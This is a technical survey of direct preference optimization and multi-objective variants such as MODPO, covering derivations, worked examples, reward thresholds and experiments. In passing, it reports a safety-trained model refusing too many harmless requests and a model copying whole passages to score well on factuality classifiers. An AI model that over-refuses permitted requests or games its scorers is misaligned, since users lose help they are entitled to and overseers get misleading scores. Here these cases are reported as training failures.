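# Multi-objective and conditioned variants of direct preference optimization

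## What explicit reward models let a trainer change, and what DPO leaves out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a longer procedure, which first trains a separate network to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model saw in training, lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current post-training, the stage that turns a model of raw text into an assistant.

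DPO's shortcut becomes a limitation when answers must meet more than one standard. A developer may want an assistant to be helpful, harmless and brief, but an answer that does better on one objective often does worse on another. With a separate reward model for each objective, the developer can wait to decide how much each should count. DPO has no separate reward model, and in its plain form it learns from a single preference judgment per pair of answers.

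### From pairs of answers to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label saying which answer is better. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. To turn such verdicts into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

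$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-reward answer's chance rises to about 73 percent, and with a two-point lead, to about 88 percent.

The longer procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first stage fits an explicit reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. In the second stage the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring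 ones more likely. The target of this stage is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, training could move the model towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or narrow the language model's output to a few high-scoring phrases.

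### How DPO removes the reward model

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too many to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

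$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, gives the DPO loss:

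$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. DPO training is ordinary classification on a fixed set of preference pairs. Each step raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the two incorrectly. In a test on summarizing forum posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. Their models had at most six billion parameters.

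DPO's derivation assumes that the reward behind the preference labels is the one the trainer wants to maximize. If raters judged helpfulness, DPO optimizes the model for helpfulness. If the trainer wanted a model to weight helpfulness at 70 percent and harmlessness at 30 percent, training it with DPO would need labels from raters who used those same weights.

Preference pairs also don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model. So pairs can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good enough. An explicit reward model fitted only to pairs has the same limitation.

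### Several objectives at once

Suppose the trainer has fitted one explicit reward model for each of $n$ objectives. The simplest way to combine them is linear scalarization, a weighted sum. The objective weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are non-negative and add up to one. Reinforcement learning on that sum is multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

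According to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), most work on multiple objectives reuses the RLHF pipeline in this way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) still describes MORLHF as the formulation that later methods use as their reference.

People disagree about the weights, so researchers usually aim for a range of trade-offs. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that no attainable model dominates. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so researchers plot an empirical one from the scores of the models they trained.

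Weighted sums do not reach every point on the front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give the geometric reason: maximizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a flat plane across the attainable scores until it last touches them, and a flat plane never touches the bottom of a dent. Imagine three models with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two dominates the third. Yet for any weights, one of them has a weighted score of at least 0.5, so the even-handed model never wins. (Tossing a coin between the two extreme models would average 0.5 on each objective, at the price of answers that are each one-sided.)

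MORLHF also takes a lot of compute, because each choice of weights needs its own reinforcement-learning run. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to one run per objective, then averages the parameters of the resulting models using whatever weights the user wants. On two summarization tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, the averaged models traced nearly the same front as separate MORLHF runs.

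### Seven abilities

Explicit rewards give a trainer at least seven kinds of flexibility, and a method can have some of them without the others.

1. Reweight the objectives without new labels.
2. Add an objective later.
3. Use signals that are not preferences, such as rules or length.
4. Impose thresholds.
5. Change the weights during training.
6. Score newly sampled answers.
7. Inspect each objective's score.

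Reweighting the objectives is the change people usually have in mind. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. As a baseline for their method, they trained models on $R - \nu C$, with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Each value needed a new training run, but raters did not have to relabel any answers. The extreme values improved one objective at the expense of the other.

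The weights give a trainer less control than the formula suggests, though. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximizes the easier one regardless of the weights. GDPO is an Nvidia method for reinforcement learning with several rewards and is unrelated to DPO despite its name.

For adding an objective later, the clearest case comes from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a reward model for helpfulness alone, fitted to conversations in which nobody asked for anything unsafe. They left it as it was and added a second term:

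$$R_{\mathrm{tot}} = R_{\mathrm{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities, estimated by a grader model, that a plain statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. Tuning the grader's prompts took 518 hand-labelled answers. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels, which refused too many harmless requests. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, so the gain over that baseline was small. The larger advantage is that a change in safety policy requires editing rules and refitting a few weights instead of relabelling data.

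Those grader probabilities already differ from preferences, and many rewards now in use involve no comparison at all. In the tool-use experiments of Liu and colleagues, one reward is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise, and another ranges from −3 to 3 depending on how well the model's tool calls match known correct ones. A trainer using DPO could convert such checks into pairs by preferring answers that pass to answers that fail. But two answers that both pass yield no label, and a label for any other pair does not record the difference in their scores.

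A trainer can use a threshold to give one objective a kind of priority that a weighted sum cannot. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method, in which an easy reward counts only once a harder one has reached a set level. This raised performance on the prioritized objective more than a larger weight did. *Safe RLHF* makes the threshold a constraint, maximizing helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Pairwise comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so Dai and colleagues also had raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and used those marks to place the boundary at a cost of zero.

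The constraint also makes the balance between objectives shift during training, because a multiplier on the cost rises while the model's answers are too harmful and falls once they are safe enough. Over three rounds, with new adversarial prompts from the second round on, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. *SAW* (2026) reports that fixed weights are still the prevailing practice and argues against them because models learn different objectives at different speeds. The evidence that adjusting the reward during training helps is fairly good but uneven. One technique from Lu and colleagues keeps the chosen weights and increases the whole reward whenever training extends the empirical Pareto front. Under one common algorithm, it improved accuracy, brevity and clarity when the weights favoured accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly when the weights were equal.

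All of this happens online, meaning that the current model keeps producing new answers that need to be scored. A reward model can score answers to any prompt, labelled or not. For *Llama 2*, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on it. Plain DPO is offline, so it learns from answers already in the dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still gives as its limitation that it depends on the dataset's quality and coverage. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO model could label its own answers to new prompts.

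Separate scores also let a developer see what went wrong. Dai and colleagues plotted every test answer by reward and cost after each round, and could see the cluster of harmful answers shrink before helpfulness rose. These scores are only estimates, since the reward and cost models used for this tracking ranked 73.95 and 70.44 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Meta's staff also tracked safety and helpfulness separately, and had GPT-4 judge the answers as well because their own reward models might favour their own chatbot. GPT-4's ratings of the chatbot were less favourable.

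### What a single label leaves out

An example from *Safe RLHF* shows why none of this can be recovered from an overall verdict. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B gives a full, well-organized response. B wins on helpfulness and A wins on harmlessness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer B leads answer A by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, B's overall lead is $2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$, so A is better when $w$ is below 0.6 and B is better when it is above. A rater who gives one overall label will presumably choose A. The rater would also choose A in a pair where A was better on both objectives and no weighting would favor B. A trainer who later wants $w = 0.7$ cannot tell the two pairs apart from these labels, and DPO will train the model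 to favor A in both. Separate labels for each objective would at least show which pairs the objectives disagree on, but not that the better answer changes at $w = 0.6$, because that depends on the sizes of the gaps, which come from a scorer.

Separate questions also seem to be easier for raters. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed on 69.00 percent of helpfulness labels and 66.53 percent of safety labels, but on only 61.65 percent of single overall preferences. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, then trained three models with each kind of label. After training on separate labels, the newest model gave more harmless answers than its original version 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent after training on single labels. For the oldest model the difference was negligible, 86.5 percent against 86.1 percent. They used the *Safe RLHF* algorithm for the separate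 labels and ordinary RLHF for the single ones, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the labels.

Developers can also lose this information after collecting it. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and developers often pool the two. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such a mixture ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this rule tends to favour compromise answers over polarizing ones.

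A Borda count records how often an answer wins but not by how much. If half the labels on the serial-killer pair came from raters who always chose the more helpful answer and half from raters who always chose the more harmless one, A and B would tie, even though weighting the scores above equally puts A ahead by half a point. DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so the same result applies to it. The share of labels from each group then acts as a rough weight on that group's objective, and whoever assembled the data set those weights, perhaps unintentionally.

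Plain DPO on overall labels therefore gives a trainer almost none of the seven abilities. Its implicit reward can score any new answer, but only on overall preference, and its reliability on unfamiliar answers has to be tested. Variants of DPO restore the separate objectives in different ways. MODPO subtracts a margin computed from the other objectives' rewards inside the loss, while other methods put the desired weights or ratings into the prompt. Many variants still use a scorer to label pairs, set margins or fill in prompts, and such a scorer is an auxiliary reward model even when the method's name implies that it has none. A comparison of the variants should therefore cover which of the seven abilities each one recovers and whose scores it uses to do so.

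## MODPO: a DPO loss with margins from other objectives' rewards

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) trains a language model on preference labels for one objective and numerical scores for the others, using a loss almost as simple as DPO's. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* as a way to get the models that MORLHF would produce, for any choice of objective weights, without reinforcement learning. They published a revised version in August 2024 as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*.

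### From a weighted reward to a loss on one objective

Take $n$ objectives with true rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. A weighted sum of rewards is still a reward, so the exact solution behind DPO holds for the MORLHF target too. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal model for these weights, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

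Plain DPO would need labels on this weighted sum itself. Zhou and colleagues instead pick one objective, $k$, for which preference pairs exist, and assume that those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r_k$. This reward is also one term of the weighted sum. Moving the other terms to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

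As in DPO, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model expresses the chance of a label on objective $k$ in terms of the model that is optimal for all the objectives together. Two substitutions make it usable: the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi^*$, and fitted scorers $\hat r_i$ replace the unknown rewards on the other objectives. The MODPO loss is then

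$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\big(\beta\, d_\theta - m\big)\right)\right]$$

where

$$d_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad m = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big(\hat r_i(x,y_w) - \hat r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner on objective $k$ only. The quantity $d_\theta$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winner and away from the loser. The margin $m$ is the winner's weighted lead on the other objectives, which is negative when the winner is worse on them. If $w_k = 1$, the margin disappears and the loss is plain DPO. The expression inside $\sigma$ is called the logit, and computing it takes two more lines of code in MODPO than in DPO.

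MODPO subtracts the margin because the model's implicit reward should reflect every objective, but a helpfulness label is evidence only about helpfulness. Subtracting the other objectives' contribution leaves the part of the reward that training on the label can correct.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that this rewriting loses no generality. For any function $g(x,y)$, every reward can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - g$ for some model $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In MODPO, $g$ is the other objectives' weighted reward, and both $g$ and $\beta$ are divided by $w_k$. So whatever the true reward on objective $k$ is, some model fits the labels exactly, and that model is optimal for the weighted sum.

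### A worked example

Suppose answer B leads answer A by 1 point on helpfulness and trails it by 2 on harmlessness. The preference pairs come from helpfulness raters, and a scorer supplies the harmlessness rewards. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, B's weighted lead is $w - 2(1-w) = 3w - 2$. At the optimum, $\beta d$ equals this lead, where $d$ is B's log-ratio minus A's.

| Helpfulness weight | Margin for B | Optimal $\beta d$ for B over A | Logit at the optimum |
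|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | (0.4 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 1 |
| 2/3 | −0.67 | 0 | (0 + 0.67) / 0.67 = 1 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 | (−1.4 + 1.6) / 0.2 = 1 |

B leads on helpfulness by 1 whatever the weights are, so the logit is 1 in every row and about 73 percent of helpfulness raters would choose B. The weights change only which model fits those labels. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 2.2 when the helpfulness weight is 0.8, and divides it by about 16 when the weight is 0.2. The direction of the shift changes at a weight of 2/3.

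A model can learn to favour A even when most labels favour B. At the start of training with $w = 0.2$, the model still equals the reference model, so $d = 0$. If a rater chose B, the logit is 8, so the loss is almost zero and the pair barely changes the model. If a rater chose A, the logit is −8 and the pair pushes the model towards A at close to full strength. The 27 percent of labels that favour A therefore account for nearly all of the change in the model until $\beta d$ reaches −1.4, where the two groups of labels balance.

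Most real datasets have only one label per pair, so a model has to learn this balance from similar pairs. By the same arithmetic, when the more helpful answer also leads by 2 on harmlessness, the logit starts at −8 and the update is strong. A run with a low helpfulness weight therefore learns mainly from pairs where the more helpful answer is also more harmless, and almost ignores pairs where it is more harmful.

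### What the trainer still has to supply

MODPO removes only one of the $n$ explicit reward models. The other $n-1$ objectives each need a scorer, which is effectively an auxiliary reward model. The trainer fits each scorer once and can reuse it for every set of weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out that each set still needs its own language model, as in MORLHF. This retraining can be a serious burden in practice. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon's product search, where priorities differ between product categories and each change of weights typically requires retraining a ranking model and searching for new training settings.

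In exchange, a trainer regains several abilities lost with plain DPO. They can change the weights without collecting new labels, and they can add an objective by adding one scorer and keeping the existing labels. The scorer doesn't have to be learned from preferences, and the trainer can inspect all its scores. Objective $k$ starts without a scorer but gets one after training, since the formula for $r_k$ above gives an implicit reward for it from the trained MODPO model and the other scores.

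MODPO only partly covers thresholds. The proof allows any function $g$, so a trainer could add a large penalty to the margin for answers below some safety score, but Zhou and colleagues tested only weighted sums. And since MODPO is offline, it has no counterpart to the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, which rises and falls depending on how harmful the model's newest answers are.

### Where the margins come from

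In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness preferences with plain DPO, then used its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_{\mathrm{harmless}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to compute margins while training other models on helpfulness preferences. No stage uses a separate network that outputs a scalar reward. The harmlessness model is also the final model for the case where harmlessness gets all the weight.

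For long-form question answering, they used three public scorers from an earlier project on fine-grained feedback instead of training their own. Two are error classifiers, one for irrelevant or repetitive text and one for wrong or unverifiable facts. Each gives +1 at the end of a clause that has no error of the type it detects and −1 at the end of a clause that has one. The third is a reward model for completeness, trained on comparisons, that gives the whole answer a continuous score.

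A scorer can be as simple as a length counter. The public code from Zhou, Liu and colleagues includes an example that trains a model to summarize long texts while balancing human preference against summary length. With these two objectives, MODPO needs no trained reward model.

To check whether the scorer's design matters, Zhou and colleagues used synthetic safety labels to compare three variants. These differed in which objective supplied the margin and in whether the scorer was a DPO model's implicit reward or an explicit one, a linear layer on top of the reference model. All three performed similarly, and none dominated the others. But the test was easy, because the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets contained the same answers with different labels, so the scorer was rating text it had already trained on. A scorer borrowed from elsewhere would not have this advantage. Which objective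 should supply the labels may also matter more in other fields. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) applies MODPO to therapeutic criteria, with a separate reward model for each, and treats the assignment of criteria to MODPO's components as a research question.

### Training with no preference labels

MODPO's derivation needs preference pairs for at least one objective. If a trainer has only scores, Zhou and colleagues suggest creating a dummy objective by taking two answers to each prompt and choosing the winner at random. Random labels favour no answer over any other, so the reward they imply depends at most on the prompt, and adding such a reward doesn't change the optimal model. The loss then classifies the random pairs, with all the real rewards in the margin.

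A short calculation shows why this works. Let $\Delta r$ be the first answer's lead in the weighted sum of all the real rewards, and set $w_k = 1$ for the dummy objective. (The weights then no longer add up to one, which does no harm here.) Write $z = \beta d - \Delta r$, with $d$ measured for the first answer over the second. Each answer wins half the time, so the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-z) = \log\!\big(2\cosh(z/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

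The minimum is at $z = 0$, where the implicit reward difference $\beta d$ equals $\Delta r$. For small errors, the loss is essentially a squared error between the two. So with random labels, MODPO is a regression that fits the model's implicit rewards to known reward differences. Zhou and colleagues note that it resembles regression methods other groups were proposing at about the same time.

This construction also works for a single objective, so it can train a model on any reward from a fixed set of answers. But every real objective now needs a reward model or some other scorer, so the method avoids MORLHF's reinforcement learning but not its reward modelling.

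### Small weights and unequal scales

The factor $1/w_k$ causes problems when the objective with the preference labels has little weight. At $w_k = 0.1$, it multiplies everything inside the logit by ten. If the scorer misjudges a harmlessness gap by half a point, the logit moves by 0.125 at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, but by 4.5 at a weight of 0.1. A shift of 4.5 is enough to change a pair from one that strongly affects training to one that hardly does. At the same weight of 0.1, the target for $\beta d$ moves by only 0.45, so the error would do limited damage if training reached the exact optimum on unlimited data. On a real dataset, a small weight lets a few pairs dominate training, and the scorer's errors help determine which pairs.

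The formula is undefined when $w_k$ is exactly zero. For that case, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the random labels and resetting $w_k$ to 1. They didn't need to do this in their two-objective safety experiments, because the harmlessness scorer was already the model for that end of the range. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) repeated the safety experiment in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* and found a similar trade-off, with one run per weight. They also used the DPO-trained scorer at zero.

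The rewards may also be in different units. Fitting $r_k$ to preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model fixes its scale, so rewards fitted this way have comparable units, although raters who often disagree produce smaller reward gaps than raters who rarely do. Rewards from a classifier or a word count have no natural relation to that scale. If the harmlessness scorer's outputs in the example above were doubled, the order of A and B would flip at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 instead of 2/3, and this change would not be visible in the nominal weights.

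Every method that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards is sensitive to the scale of each reward. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) demonstrates this in a tiny environment with two objectives. Multiplying one reward by 20 made the learner choose that objective's best action even when the weights were equal or favoured the other objective. *MO-GRPO* (2025) modifies a common reinforcement-learning algorithm so that rescaling individual rewards no longer affects the result. The MODPO loss has no comparable safeguard. A trainer can standardize the scores before choosing weights, but a weight of 0.5 then means equal importance per standard deviation, which may not be what the trainer intended.

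Summing many small rewards can also favor longer answers. Zhou and colleagues noticed that answers grew longer as they put more weight on factuality. They explained that the factuality reward encourages a model to state as many facts as possible, whether or not the question calls for them.

### Tests on safety and question answering

The safety experiments used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. All the models started from a reproduction of Alpaca, the seven-billion-parameter chat model that generated the dataset's answers. Zhou and colleagues trained models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

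They ran the comparison twice, including a synthetic version in which they used two public reward models to relabel all the pairs and later grade the results, so the objectives behind the labels were known exactly. In this version, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as MORLHF's under both a loose KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) and a tight one ($\beta = 0.5$). MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suspect that harmlessness suits reinforcement learning because refusing is an easy strategy to find. MODPO's advantage was larger under the tight penalty, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model in that setting.

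MODPO also beat two simpler extensions of DPO in both settings. DPO soups applies the parameter averaging of *Rewarded soups* to DPO-trained models. DPO loss weighting trains on both sets of labels at once and weights the two losses. Zhou and colleagues argue that MODPO beats loss weighting partly because it handles one objective at a time, with a fixed margin for each pair, while loss weighting has to learn from two sets of noisy labels together.

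The second version of the experiment used the original human labels. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because rating these answers for helpfulness violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better Pareto front, measured by how often each model's answers beat the starting model's.

Sample answers show the effect of the weights. When a user asks for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model trained only on helpfulness gives a name and a street address, the model at 0.4 gives a public office address, and the model at 0.1 declines. But an intermediate weight doesn't always produce a sensible compromise. Asked for lessons in selling drugs, the model at 0.4 first refuses, then advises the user to research which drugs are in demand. Zhou and colleagues call this answer harmful.

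Zhou and colleagues used long-form question answering to test rewards that were not preferences. In the QA-Feedback dataset, each question comes with Wikipedia passages, and annotators both compared answers and marked the spans that contained errors. The researchers paired overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness in turn, and gave the preference objective weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The models started from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

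MODPO did better than MORLHF on all three pairs of objectives, at a similar distance from the reference model. The gap was widest for relevance and factuality. A possible reason is that the classifiers for these two objectives output only +1 or −1, and combining these discrete rewards with a continuous preference score makes the reinforcement learning gradients noisier. The gap was smaller for completeness, which has a continuous score.

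This experiment scored answers with reward models trained on the same data, including the classifiers that supplied the margins, so a high score does not guarantee a good answer. For example, at a low preference weight, the model sometimes copied a whole passage to avoid factual errors. For a question about how many Indian states the Congress party governed, Zhou and colleagues present the answer "29 states and 7 union territories" as less hallucinated than "28 states". Both answers are far too high, since the passage supplied with the question says the Congress-led alliance held power in three states and one territory.

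The saving in compute is clearer.

| Task | MODPO, GPU hours per model | MORLHF, GPU hours per model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 |

GPU time grows in proportion to the number of weightings for both methods, so the ratio between them stays the same. At the rates measured for question answering, training the 66 models that cover three objectives in weight steps of 0.1 would take about 620 GPU hours with MODPO and 2,240 with MORLHF. MODPO's training was also about as stable as DPO's, judging by their similar accuracy in classifying the training pairs.

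Zhou and colleagues extended the question-answering task to three objectives, using the ten possible weightings in steps of one third. They first tested relevance, factuality and completeness, with random labels and all three scorers in the margin. But a model can improve factuality and completeness together by copying from the passages, which leaves little three-way trade-off, so in a second experiment they replaced completeness with human preference and trained on the real labels. MODPO's front dominated MORLHF's in both experiments, by a wide gap in the second.

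No human evaluators judged these results. Zhou and colleagues list this first among their limitations, which also include the small number of objectives and the lack of harder tasks such as mathematics and multi-turn conversations. Their plots also omit checkpoints that aren't on any front. They tested each run every tenth of an epoch, so the fronts show each run's best checkpoints rather than the results of stopping at a fixed point. This makes the fronts look better for all the methods compared, so it doesn't obviously favour MODPO.

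### What "equivalent to MORLHF" assumes

Zhou and colleagues say that MODPO has exactly the same solutions as MORLHF. The algebra supports this for idealized versions of both methods. The Bradley–Terry model must describe the labels on objective $k$, and the scorers must give the same rewards on the other objectives that MORLHF would use. If those rewards are wrong, the two methods can still produce the same wrong model. Both methods also have the limits of a weighted sum, including that it can't reach trade-offs in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

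To prove such a result for their own DPO variant, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, assume not only Bradley–Terry but also that the model can represent the target closely, the dataset is large enough, and training ends near the best model available. The dataset's size matters because each pair has only one label. If a flexible model memorizes that B won a certain pair, it can keep lowering the loss by raising $d$ forever, in MODPO as in DPO, instead of settling at the 0.4 or −1.4 of the worked example. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this tendency in DPO's implicit rewards.

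Yang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF-optimal model gives each preferred answer the higher probability. That condition isn't necessary, because with unlimited Bradley–Terry data the RLHF-optimal model also minimizes the expected DPO loss, whichever answer it makes more probable. But they are right that the shared optimum can still favour the worse answer. In the worked example with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies B's relative probability by 2.2. If the reference model was three times as likely to write A as B, the trained model still writes A more often, even though B has the higher weighted reward. MORLHF would give the same result, so a trainer who wants B to be more likely has to lower $\beta$ or start from a different model.

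A more serious difference in practice is coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the answers the target model would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes it one of the conditions for learning the target model from preferences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that training can push both direct preference losses and reward models beyond what the data support. MODPO learns only from answers collected beforehand, usually from the reference model. If none of them is both safe and useful, MODPO has no example of such an answer to learn from, whatever the weights. MORLHF samples new answers during training, so it can learn from a good one when it appears, provided that its reward models score it highly.

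Finally, MORLHF has to reach its own optimum, and in the question-answering experiments it apparently did not. It was trained to maximize scores from the same reward models that were later used to evaluate the results. At the optimum, no other model could have had a higher weighted score at the same distance from the reference model, yet MODPO's models did. Their lead is therefore evidence of how hard it was to run reinforcement learning well on these rewards, and better-tuned MORLHF runs could have narrowed it.

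## How well a few MODPO models cover other weights

Tsoi and Dönmez, of the University of Stuttgart, tested two possible ways to avoid training a separate MODPO model for every set of weights. If one model improves both objectives at once, users may not need a choice of weights. Otherwise, a developer might reuse models trained at a few weights to cover the weights in between.

### Predicting whether two objectives conflict

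They began with two measurements that a developer can take before any MODPO training. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs on which the objectives favor different answers, counting only pairs where each objective has a clear winner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, had already trained MODPO models on equally large samples in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the pairs conflicted. The Pareto front got worse as the share rose, but with fewer conflicts the models also differed less from one weight to the next, which left less room for steering. Leaving out conflicting pairs also lowered the average reward in all nine settings of *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a study of which pairs to select for training.

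The other measurement is the correlation between scores on the two objectives across test prompts. The reference model generates one answer to each prompt, and a reward model scores each answer on both objectives. This compares answers to different prompts, whereas MODPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If some prompts are easier, their answers will score well on both objectives, and the correlation will be high even if the objectives conflict within each prompt.

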